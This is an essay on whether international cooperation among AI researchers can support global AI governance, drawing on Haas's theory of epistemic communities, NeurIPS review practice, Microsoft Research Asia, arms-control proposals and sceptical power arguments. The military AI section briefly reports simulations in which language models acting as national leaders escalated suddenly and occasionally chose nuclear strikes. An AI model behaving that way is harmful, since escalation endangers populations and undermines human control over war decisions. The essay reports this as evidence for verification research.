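# International Scientific Cooperation in AI Research and Whether It Can Support Global Governance

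## How AI research is done across borders

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and test computer systems that recognise images, write programs, hold conversations and do other things that once took human intelligence. They work at universities and companies in many countries, and they cooperate internationally by reading and reviewing one another's papers, writing papers together and taking jobs in one another's institutions. Global governance consists of the shared assessments, standards, monitoring and binding rules that states use to handle a problem together. AI systems can do harm far from where their developers built them, through accident or misuse, and some people hope that scientific cooperation can help to produce this governance. How reasonable that hope is depends a good deal on what form the cooperation takes.

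### From an idea to a published paper

A typical collaboration might begin when a doctoral student in Beijing and a former classmate, now at a university in Toronto, have an idea for training image-recognition systems on less data. They would split the experiments, share code online and test the method on a public data set that other groups already use, so that anyone can compare the scores. Neither government has to take part. However, national guidelines typically expect academics in this position to check a partner's institution against sanctions lists and to consider whether somebody could misuse the results (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*).

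When the results look good, the pair post a preprint, a version of the paper that anyone can read before other scientists have reviewed it, and then submit the paper to a conference. In many sciences journals matter most, but the newest AI results often appear at international conferences. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) found that the usual publication databases cover these conferences so poorly that they had to extract authors' affiliations from the papers themselves.

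One of the main conferences is NeurIPS, the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. For the 2026 meeting, full papers were due on 6 May and authors learned the decision on 24 September, according to NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* (2026). Between those dates, papers go through double-blind review, in which reviewers do not see the authors' names and authors never learn the reviewers'. Under the handbook that NeurIPS (2026) issues to authors and reviewers, people cannot review a paper if they work at an author's institution, supervised an author's doctorate or wrote a research article with an author in the previous three years. The reviewers of the Beijing–Toronto paper are therefore probably strangers to both authors, and may work anywhere. Reviewers can still find out who wrote a paper, because NeurIPS permits preprints that carry the authors' names and only instructs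 reviewers not to look for them. After the first round, the authors answer each review in writing, the reviewers discuss the answers, and an area chair (a researcher who oversees a batch of papers) recommends a decision.

If NeurIPS accepts the paper, it publishes the reviews and discussion alongside it and asks the authors to link to their code, so that a group in a third country can rerun the experiment or build on it. Somebody normally has to present the work in person, which in 2026 means going to Sydney, from 6 December, or to a satellite meeting in Atlanta or Paris. NeurIPS (2026) describes this as its first conference at three sites across the world. The handbook also refers authors to US State Department guidelines on which institutions are eligible, so national law affects the conference too, as a dispute over sanctions has shown.

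*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports 21,575 submissions to the main track, up from 9,467 in 2020. The chairs accepted 5,290, about a quarter, with the help of 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. They write that growth brought in less experienced reviewers and made decisions noisier, and that worries about collusion rings and fake reviewer accounts led them to rely less on reviewers' own choices of what to review. They also report that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed critical in private. Acceptance at NeurIPS therefore means that a few qualified people found a paper sound and interesting, not that the field agrees with it. A government that wants to know what the field thinks needs somebody to synthesize the findings of thousands of such papers.

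### People, laboratories and models

Researchers share knowledge by moving between countries as well as by publishing papers, because much of what they know about getting an experiment to work is never published. This movement usually starts with foreign study. A student takes a first degree at home and a doctorate abroad, then stays or returns, and either way has former classmates and supervisors in another country. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) write in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* that researchers from China have long been among the largest contributors to cutting-edge AI research at American companies and universities.

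Researchers extend these networks when they change jobs. Kai-Fu Lee, born in Taipei and trained at two American universities, ran Microsoft's first research laboratory in China and then Google's Chinese business, and later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Companies also open laboratories abroad, usually to hire people who would rather not emigrate.

Openly released models are the newest and most impersonal channel. A company that trains a large model can publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model, run it and adapt it without contacting the people who made it. A technique can reach another country this way within hours. For governance, sharing a model creates a weaker tie than writing a paper together, because the two sides don't have to discuss anything or agree on how to test the model for dangers.

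### Microsoft Research Asia and residual networks

The best-known case of research across the United States and China began in 1998, when Microsoft founded the Beijing laboratory now called Microsoft Research Asia, with Lee as its first director. In December 2015, four of its researchers posted a preprint about a problem that was holding the field back.

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layer below. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that adding layers to an ordinary network could make it less accurate. On ImageNet, a shared collection of labelled photographs, a 34-layer network had an error rate of 28.54 per cent, against 27.94 per cent for an 18-layer one. In principle the extra layers should do no harm, because they could copy their input and leave the result unchanged.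 The deeper network did worse even on the photographs it had trained on, so the problem was that it trained poorly, not that it memorised the examples too closely.

Their remedy was to have each block of layers learn only the change it should make to its input. If a block receives x and should produce H(x), it learns the difference, or residual, F(x) = H(x) − x. A shortcut connection carries x around the block and adds it back, so the output is F(x) + x. A block that should leave x unchanged then only has to push F(x) towards zero, which is easier to learn than copying x exactly. With shortcuts, which added no parameters, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03 per cent, below the 18-layer version's 27.88 per cent. The team went up to 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet classification competition with a combination of networks whose top five predictions missed the right label only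 3.57 per cent of the time.

The result spread quickly, in large part because of the field's conventions. The competition's test server reported the final score, so other researchers didn't have to rely on Microsoft's own account. The method also ran on common software libraries without changes to the training procedure. MacroPolo (2019), a think tank on China's economy, recounted that by 2017 residual networks were one of the core advances behind AlphaGo Zero, the program with which the London laboratory DeepMind mastered Go. Bela, in *AI paper by 4 Chinese paved way for ChatGPT, AlphaGo*, reports that an analysis by the journal *Nature* ranked the residual networks paper as the most cited of the twenty-first century, with between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database.

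This paper would not count as international co-authorship, which requires affiliations in at least two countries, because all four authors worked in Beijing. All four took their first degrees in mainland China, and Microsoft noted at the time that two were interns from Chinese universities. The work was international because of its American employer, the shared benchmark and the later careers of the laboratory's researchers. Kaiming He, the first author, moved to Facebook's AI laboratory in 2016 and to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024. Other alumni became senior leaders at the Chinese companies SenseTime and DeepSeek. The laboratory also built strong local ties. Among 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, Yamauchi and Katsurai found 1,919 that companies and academic institutions had written together. Microsoft Research Asia contributed to 612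 of them, more than any other company laboratory, and eight of the ten academic institutions with the most such papers are in mainland China.

So both countries gained. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the same is true of American ventures in China more generally, which gave the firms access to a market and to talent and gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. It is hard to say which side gained more, and people who read the same history disagree about whether it is a success or a warning.

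Microsoft has become more cautious. According to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed company sources, the firm considered closing the laboratory but decided to relocate some of its top people instead. By then, American export controls had cut off its engineers in China from some advanced chips and models. In 2024 Microsoft offered 1,000 top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers left for Chinese universities and companies instead. The laboratory now has sites in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore as well as in China. One famous laboratory cannot represent the whole field, but its history suggests that scientific ties can grow for two decades with little government help and still be vulnerable once governments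 take an interest.

### Coordination, collaboration and cooperation

The word "cooperation" covers activities that require very different amounts of trust, and Bucknall and colleagues propose definitions that separate them. Coordination means that parties acknowledge shared views, or agree on common goals and pursue them independently. Their example is the Seoul Ministerial Statement, in which ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a shared intention to guide AI towards beneficial uses but undertook no joint work. Collaboration means pursuing a shared goal together, as when staff from the American and British AI Safety Institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks, ran a joint testing exercise. Cooperation includes both, so the term would cover a diplomatic agreement on AI as well as the joint research that carries it out.

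By these definitions, the Beijing–Toronto paper is a fairly deep collaboration between two people. Governments can cooperate much less than their researchers do. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, but Bucknall and colleagues found little official cooperation when they surveyed ties between the two governments in 2025. The two presidents did not discuss AI at a meeting until 2023, and their governments had held one dialogue dedicated to it, in Geneva in May 2024. The governments had also agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on the use of nuclear weapons under human control. This agreement is coordination because each side makes the same commitment about its own forces.

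### What global governance would require

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight functions that international bodies might perform. Two of them, building advanced AI jointly and widening access to it, are mainly about spreading its benefits. The other six concern risk and reduce to four requirements. The division of labour in the last two columns of the table is inferred from what each task involves.

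| Requirement | What it involves | What scientists could supply | What only governments can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Safety research and an agreed account of what AI systems can do and how they could cause harm | Nearly all of it, given access to the systems | An official mandate, and legal power to make companies disclose information |
| Common standards | Agreed tests, safety practices and thresholds, with help in applying them | Technical content and drafts | Adoption into law |
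| Monitoring and verification | Audits and checks that developers and states do what they have promised | Methods, instruments and trained inspectors | Rights of entry to laboratories and data centres, and consent to inspection by a rival |
| Binding rules with enforcement | Treaties, licences, controls on chips and other inputs, and penalties | Advice | The rules and the penalties |

The scientists' share shrinks from the top row to the bottom. Even in the top row, it depends on companies, which own the most advanced models and decide who may examine them. Ho and colleagues name access to models as a main obstacle for any international safety project. There are also fewer existing institutions toward the bottom. In 2023, Ho and colleagues found several early efforts to build consensus and some standard-setting, but little oversight or certification. The only working control on inputs was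 a set of restrictions that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands imposed on sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, rather than a rule that all of these states shared.

Scientists enforce some rules of their own. NeurIPS refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. It can also throw out papers by people who collude in reviewing, and report those people to their employers. These penalties work because researchers want to publish. They cannot constrain military laboratories or companies that don't publish their results, which are the actors a governance regime would most need to reach.

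There are three positions on whether a research community that crosses borders this easily can help meet the requirements in the table, especially those that depend on states. The first is that it can be a foundation for governance, because people who share methods and standards of evidence can agree on the risks and persuade their governments. The second, more sceptical, is that governments and companies will decide according to their own interests, whatever the scientists agree. Bucknall and colleagues are closest to the third, which is that rivals should cooperate only on selected safety problems, such as verification methods, where joint work reveals little that either side could use against the other.

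## The case that a shared research community can support global governance

Many people who see the research community as a foundation for governance draw on the political scientist Peter Haas. In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) tried to explain why states sometimes coordinate policy on technical problems when the balance of power gives them no obvious reason to. He argued that governments facing an unfamiliar problem often don't know their own interests, so they ask experts. If the experts in different countries belong to the same network, the governments may all get the same advice.

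### What counts as an epistemic community

Haas called such a network an epistemic community. Its members have recognised expertise in a field and can credibly claim that their knowledge bears on policy. They also share four things, which are easy to illustrate with AI:

- values that give them a reason to act, such as the belief that nobody should release a system that could help to kill large numbers of people
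- causal beliefs about what produces the problem and what a given policy would do about it
- standards of evidence, so that they agree on which experiment would show that a model is dangerous
- a policy aim, meaning a set of practical problems to which they apply their expertise because they think people will be better off as a result

A group needs all four to count as an epistemic community. An interest group may have values and a policy aim, but it will keep lobbying even when the evidence contradicts its position, whereas Haas expects members of an epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new findings undermine their causal beliefs. In disputes over whaling, the scientists who studied whales formed an epistemic community, while the managers of whaling companies were an interest group. Economists as a profession don't qualify because they share methods but no single policy aim,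 though a school within economics, such as the Keynesians, might.

By this definition, the people who submit papers to NeurIPS are a profession. The much smaller set of researchers who study the risks of AI and want governments to limit them is a better candidate for an epistemic community. I don't think its size weakens the case much, since the communities that Haas and his co-authors studied were also fairly small and formed alliances with the professions around them. But figures on how much AI researchers in general collaborate are only indirect evidence about the smaller group that is supposed to persuade governments.

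Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, although Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most research on such communities had concentrated on groups of scientists. For AI, a useful network would probably include lawyers, weapons inspectors and company engineers.

Haas also thought such people might resist pressure from their employers because they care about the shared aim and because colleagues elsewhere give them moral support when their views are unpopular. Atmospheric scientists at a company with money at stake in the ozone dispute stuck to their scientific beliefs against its immediate economic needs. The American surgeon general C. Everett Koop personally opposed abortion but resisted political pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. These cases are encouraging, but they don't show how many others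 gave in.

### Why governments ask

Haas thought that technical problems often leave a state unsure what it wants or how to get it, although many theories of international politics presume that it knows both. One reason is that the success of a state's policy may depend heavily on what other states choose. Another is that an action may have many consequences that nobody can estimate well. A government considering limits on AI faces both problems. Its limits may achieve little if a rival ignores them, and it can't easily predict what people will do with a new model.

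To settle such questions, officials need someone to explain what causes what, which raw data and intelligence about a rival's intentions can't do. They may not realise this until a crisis reveals how little they understood, although experts can sometimes have the same effect by publishing an alarming result. In the confusion that follows, leaders find it hard to tell who their allies are or which policy will help them keep power, and the usual procedures may stop working. Leaders therefore rely less than usual on political calculation and more on expert advice.

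Leaders also consult experts for less admirable reasons, such as to justify a decision they have already made or to have somebody to blame if it goes wrong. Haas accepted this but argued that experts brought in for political reasons sometimes steer policy towards goals the leaders never had in mind.

### From expert agreement to agreement between states

Suppose that researchers in Beijing, London and San Francisco test a new kind of model and find that it gives novices real help in making a dangerous virus. They know one another from conferences and joint papers, and they accept the same test, so each group can repeat the others' results. After some argument they agree on a cause, such as virology papers in the training data, and on a remedy, which is to filter the data and test every such model before release. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior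 scientists from China and Western countries, are an attempt at this first step, agreement among scientists on the danger and the remedy.

Next, members of the group take advisory posts. One joins the British government's AI institute, another advises a Chinese ministry and a third moves to an agency in Washington. Haas emphasized this step. In the case studies he introduced, experts gained influence by taking positions in advisory and regulatory bodies, and he concluded that the use of shared knowledge in policy depends on whether its holders can win bureaucratic power.

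The advisers then give their governments the same account of what causes the problem and how to address it. They might tell officials directly where the national interest lies, or explain the facts and let officials work it out. For example, officials might conclude that they have a stake in how foreign companies test their models, because a virus made with a foreign model would reach their own population too. The advisers also rule out policies they think can't work, so officials in each country choose from a similar, shorter list.

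The governments can bargain over who pays and who inspects whom because they already agree that there is a danger. A government persuaded by its own experts may also persuade others that lack such experts. If the governments create a permanent international body, its staff keep supplying the shared account, and Haas thought that cooperation could then persist after the powers that first insisted on it had become too weak to do so.

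This mechanism can work even if the experts are wrong. Haas said explicitly that he was studying their influence, not the correctness of their advice. Agreement among experts can also work against cooperation. When states tried to coordinate policy on international commodity markets, new knowledge led to a consensus that there were no joint gains, and the effort collapsed. The argument for AI therefore also has to assume that a correct picture of the risks would show each state that it gains from mutual restraint. That seems plausible for engineered pandemics and accidents, but it is much less obvious for a military system that might give one side a lasting advantage.

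Haas claimed less for expert networks than some of the people who cite him. He wrote that how far states follow these networks still depends strongly on power, and that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, officials tend to decide on political grounds. He also set a demanding standard for showing that a community had influence. Researchers should compare countries where it was active with countries where it wasn't, look at policy before and after, and consider other explanations. Writers who apply the theory to AI have mostly argued from precedent instead.

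### Trust between China and the West

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) applied Haas's theory to relations between East Asia and the West. It followed a workshop with scholars from British, Chinese and Japanese institutions. Its main claim is that more of the mistrust comes from misunderstanding, and less from real disagreement, than people suppose. For example, in 2017 the Chinese government published a plan that, on one translation, aimed to make China "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Other translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center", and Eric Schmidt, formerly executive chairman of Google's parent company, told an audience that China meant to dominate the industry. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may also have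 been wrong by a factor of about ten.

If errors like these drive policy, people who read both languages and trust one another can do a lot of good with few resources. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues think academics are well placed to do this because they can talk more freely with foreign colleagues than officials or company staff can, and can work together even if they strongly criticise each other's governments. They recommend translating key documents, moving major conferences between continents and setting up exchanges for doctoral students. Interviewed by Gabbott in *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh cited the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists kept talking through the Cold War.

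They also require less agreement among governments. Haas's experts share values, but the states they advise don't have to. Western and Buddhist thinkers can support the same human rights despite very different views of humanity's place in the cosmos. Similarly, two governments might accept the same rule about testing AI for different reasons. A critic could reply that rules reached this way have too little shared basis to last once following them becomes burdensome. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a rule with several independent justifications should be more durable than a rule with one.

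ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues offer mixed evidence that experts can influence powerful actors. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon project to analyse footage with AI. Researchers in several other countries supported them, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The campaign succeeded against an employer that needed its staff, but the Pentagon was free to find another contractor. International campaigns by experts also helped to put autonomous weapons on the agenda at the United Nations. By late 2018, 28 countries supported a ban, but the United States and Russia were among those opposed. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far cross-cultural alliances can constrain the United States, China and the largest companies.

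### Military AI

Supporters most often cite the precedent of nuclear arms control. Emanuel Adler's study, in the same special issue as Haas's essay, credited a community of American strategists and scientists with much of the groundwork for it. Maas (2019) drew on that history to argue that organised epistemic communities can catalyse arms control for military AI. Maas also argued that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures that complex and tightly linked systems produce even when nobody does anything unusual, and that promises of meaningful human control are therefore largely inadequate. If so, rivals share at least an interest in avoiding accidental war.

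In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give researchers a more practical job than advising, which is to help make limits on military AI verifiable. Nuclear treaties work partly because inspectors can check compliance by measurement. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors detected neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system will escalate a crisis. In simulations the paper cites, language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated suddenly, and in rare cases chose nuclear strikes. Diplomats can't write a verifiable limit on this behaviour until somebody works out how to define and detect it, and AI researchers are the people most likely to do so.

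Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to agree on definitions of prohibited capabilities, and on which parts of a system a state could open to inspection, such as its weights, code or logs. They also suggest monitoring the computing power used for military AI. This would work only if computing power is a better indicator of danger in military systems than in AI generally, which they present as a hypothesis to test. The expert network they envision includes military strategists and diplomats as well as scientists.

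They acknowledge that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy. They also acknowledge that the Biological Weapons Convention has gone without formal verification for decades because biology involves many private actors, widespread expertise and mostly civilian technology, and that these obstacles are at least as serious for software. They concede that getting every advanced military power to be more open currently looks impossible, but reply that this difficulty makes the risk more urgent. That is a good reason to do the research, but I don't see how it makes governments more likely to adopt the results.

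Some organisers are already trying to assemble the network. In April 2026 a research centre in California brought together more than 100 people from universities, governments, American national laboratories and AI companies to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe this "Asilomar process", which they help to run, as a way to agree on restraint before a technology becomes entrenched in weapons programmes. The secretariat later released seven principles, including that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. Several leading AI companies and some states have endorsed the need for the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027. In Haas's terms this is an early stage, and the organisers say they must now reach people who were not already convinced.

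### A joint laboratory

A more ambitious version of the position is that states should fund a shared laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI". CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, was founded in 1954 after leading scientists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied governments for it, according to Chatham House, a London think tank. The idea has supporters inside the industry. According to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), the head of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed that developers would collaborate scientifically as they neared artificial general intelligence, AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, compares AI development to a world where one person constructs each building, without the time or expertise to do it well, because the law or distrust between countries prevents people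 from teaming up. Brundage is not sure that a joint laboratory is the right overall plan.

Compared with a network of advisers, such a laboratory would depend less on companies for access, because its scientists would have advanced models of their own to study. People from different states would work on the same systems every day, a much closer tie than writing an occasional paper together. The boldest design would also help with verification. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, describes a single facility where all frontier training would take place, alongside an international agency to monitor computing. Only countries that made a verifiable commitment to safe practices could import chips in large numbers. States would have less need to guess what their rivals were training, but they would have to give up training frontier models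 at home.

Most of the European plans for a joint AI laboratory would do little for relations between the United States and China, though they might produce good research and useful ties among allies. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a laboratory where expert boards advise and member states keep ultimate control. The first members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, in CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026), want a single centre that would restore Europe's technological sovereignty. When the president of the European Commission promised in 2025 to "replicate the success of CERN", it was unclear whether Switzerland, which hosts CERN, could fully take part, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland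 risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*.

*The European Commission is playing with words*, a viewpoint in Science|Business, points out that CERN rests on a binding treaty. Its founders pooled money because none of them could match the superpowers alone. Bohr's lobbying fits Haas's mechanism, but the governments he lobbied had a strong reason to agree. The United States and China, by contrast, can each afford to train frontier models without the other. A laboratory that included both would need considerable political agreement before it opened, so it looks more like a way to deepen cooperation than to start it.

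### The argument as premises

With the joint laboratory set aside as an optional extra, the position comes down to five premises:

1. The community is international. Researchers in the states that matter most, including the United States and China, work together closely enough to share methods and standards of evidence.
2. It withstands political pressure. Its members keep their ties, and keep giving honest advice, when their governments are hostile to each other.
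3. It has the relevant knowledge. Its members understand the most advanced AI systems well enough to say what is dangerous and what would help.
4. It agrees. Experts in different countries would give their governments much the same account of the danger and the remedy.
5. Governments listen. They let that account change what they do, including when it is costly.

If all five premises hold, rival states will receive the same credible advice and act on it, which would make shared rules much easier to reach. Later sections test each premise. None has to hold perfectly, and supporters can also defend a weaker conclusion, that experts whom governments ignore on binding treaties might still produce shared evidence and technical standards.

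The premises are harder to satisfy together than separately. Experts gain influence by taking government posts, but those posts give their governments more power over what they say and whom they meet. And many of the people who best understand the most advanced systems work for companies with commercial reasons to keep them from sharing what they know with colleagues abroad.

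## The case that governments and companies decide, not scientists

Sceptics may doubt that governments will change course because of AI researchers, even if those researchers are well connected, honest and well informed. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) points out that governments still struggle to act on climate change although scientists broadly agree about it, while AI moves faster, with no comparable agreement and even less willingness to act together.

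Sceptics make two independent arguments. The first is that states and companies have strong reasons to ignore inconvenient advice, and nobody can make them take it. The second is that researchers from a few rich countries and China have no standing to speak for everyone else.

### Power

Scholars of international politics often explain institutions in terms of power, interests or ideas. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicts that power will be particularly useful for explaining how great-power rivalry shapes AI regulation. Haas's theory is mostly about ideas. A power theorist would reply that states see AI as a source of military and economic strength, so they consult scientists on how to gain more of that strength and rarely on whether to seek less of it.

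A ministry's advisers might warn that thieves could easily copy the country's best model, and also recommend delaying the next model by six months for more safety tests. The ministry would probably act on the warning, because preventing theft protects the country's lead, and shelve the recommendation, because a rival might not wait, even if the evidence for both were equally good. On this view, scientists' influence should be judged by whether governments take advice they dislike, more than by how often they consult experts.

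If this is right, states should become less interested in limiting a technology as they become able to use it. Chesterman sees roughly this pattern with autonomous weapons. States began discussing these weapons at UN weapons talks in 2014, and a group of government experts has met annually since 2017. But the states most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments.

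Sceptics can point to the US government's clear rejection of the scientists' project in early 2026. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of the White House science office said "We totally reject global governance of AI" and described the administration's plan as a strategy for winning the AI race. The United States still signed the summit's Delhi Declaration along with 91 countries and organisations, including China, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. Later that year, the United States was discussing AI with Beijing. A sceptic would say that signing a declaration requires almost nothing of a government.

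Chinese leaders have been more receptive to AI safety, but for mixed reasons. An expert interviewed by the China Media Project noted that a 2024 decision by the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, the first direct reference in such a senior document to AI as a matter of public safety. The expert also thought officials had come to see AI governance as an issue of national power. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained linked to geopolitical competition.

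Companies weaken the scientists' position further. Chesterman argues that a few private firms decide what frontier systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release them. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect human rights. States still have some strong powers, such as American controls on chip exports, but even these depend on who is in office. The Biden administration extended controls to the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, and the next administration declined to enforce the rule.

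Companies, like scientists, are eager to advise uncertain officials, and they can influence what a government takes its interests to be. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told the new president in 2025 that America must win the "AI war". *The Silicon Valley Effect* makes the broader claim that the leading AI companies shape treaties as well as domestic law to protect their business.

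The political scientist David Toke made a similar complaint about Haas's theory long before the current AI boom, arguing that it gives experts too much influence at the expense of interest groups and social movements. Dunlop replied in *Epistemic Communities* that Toke had misread the theory as treating experts' knowledge as superior, but agreed that experts' relationship with other groups is a problem for the theory. The problem is unusually bad in AI because many of the experts work for the same employers as the lobbyists.

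### Kalish's comparison of the United States and China

The most direct test of Haas's theory in the field of AI safety is *Existential Risk* (Kalish, 2025), a College of William & Mary thesis on why an international coalition of researchers and advocates failed to gain lasting influence over policy in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. Kalish concludes that great-power competition limited what the coalition could achieve. Poor organisation alone doesn't explain the failure, in Kalish's account, because the coalition had many attributes of an epistemic community.

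In the United States, the Biden administration was at first receptive to safety regulation. Political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate then eroded that support, and policy returned to deploying AI for strategic advantage. In China, the state backed ethical principles for AI and gave some of the experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first. Kalish concludes that a state can sideline even a strong community of experts when their aims conflict with its ideas about power and technological dominance.

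The thesis shows that having the right kind of network isn't enough, which is a problem for people who argue from Haas. It is less convincing when it names rivalry as the cause. Both countries are great powers competing over AI, so the comparison lacks a state outside the rivalry that might have listened. The timing also fits poorly. The Biden administration imposed its main controls on chip sales to China in October 2022, when it was supposedly still receptive to safety, so competition and receptiveness coexisted for a while. The later change was at least partly due to domestic politics, as was China's demand for ideological conformity, which the Communist Party would probably want even without a foreign rival. And a study of two countries over ten years can't show what happens after a serious accident, or in a state that buys its AI from abroad.

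"Sidelined" may also be too strong for China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traces the country's AI safety association, CnAISDA, to a small group of Chinese scientists who worried about the technology in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese researchers attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and signed a global statement on extinction risk, which helped make safety a respectable policy topic. Internationally connected experts then developed a body that could take part in global discussions. This matches much of Haas's mechanism, although safety still ranked below economic growth.

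### Domestic and private rules first

If governments won't accept international rules, one response is to build rules at home and hope they spread. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that AI might one day need global oversight but sees no current path to it. The United States and China disagree about much else, including technical standards, and Ball doubts that anyone could enforce even a few global prohibitions without surveillance of AI use everywhere. A country that already has working rules would be better placed to use a brief diplomatic opening than one that has only principles.

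In Ball's own design, a legislature would set up a commission to license several private regulators. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and submit to an audit about once a year. In return, the developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission revoked a regulator's licence, every company that regulator had certified would lose its protection, so a careful company would have a reason to avoid a lax regulator. Ball thinks private regulators could operate across borders more easily than governments can.

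The scheme's incentive is its weak point internationally. Protection from lawsuits is valuable in the United States, where lawsuits are common, but it would offer little to a Chinese developer and nothing to an army. The scheme is also voluntary. Still, private regulators would need tests and people to run them, so a shared research community could supply much of their technical content without any government having to sign a treaty.

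In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel" for the two rivals and describes it as modest and pragmatic but vital. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, this is coordination and doesn't require collaboration. It is suitable if the sceptics are mostly right, because each government can act for its own reasons. But neither government would know whether the other was doing what it said unless they also agreed on a way to check.

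### How defenders answer the power argument

Defenders reply that rivalry between states does not always stop experts from influencing governments. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) cites the part that nuclear arms control experts played in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War. But the same paper reports doubts about whether experts on military AI are a coherent enough group to play a similar role. The treaty also limited only one type of weapon, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole for this reason. A limit on training large models could affect hospitals and banks as well as armies, so a government that accepted one would give up more than the treaty's signatories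 did.

Another reply is that governments have misjudged their interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the belief that a country must sacrifice regulation to stay ahead, arguing that the only advantage worth having is the ability to deploy powerful technology while managing its risks. It also draws on the view that AI competition is a security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself frighten the other. If that is right, experts could help by telling each side which of its fears are mistaken. A sceptic can accept all of this and still ask why officials haven't noticed their mistake. If the reason is that companies and hawks are more persuasive than scientists, the power argument still holds.

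Events in 2026 offer some support for both sides. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos Preview model, worries about cybersecurity led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of frontier models before release. So a government hostile to global rules responded to evidence of danger. But Chesterman notes that the arrangement was voluntary and its tests classified. Foreign scientists can't repeat classified tests, so the government was relying on its own experts, and there is little sign that an international scientific community persuaded it.

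### Legitimacy

Even if Washington and Beijing decided to follow the scientists, a government in Nairobi or Lima could still ask why it should accept rules based on advice that its own researchers had little part in. That question matters if, as Haas (2018) argued in *Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics*, the influence of scientific institutions over states depends on how legitimate those institutions seem to the relevant audiences.

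The exclusion is easiest to see in official agreements. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members were party to all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that only 6 of 40 countries surveyed had signed all five of the main international declarations on AI safety. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, object that organisers invite poorer countries to the sidelines or ask them to sign texts others have drafted. But exclusion can't fully explain why countries don't sign, because five Latin American states helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention and none of them had signed it by July 2025.

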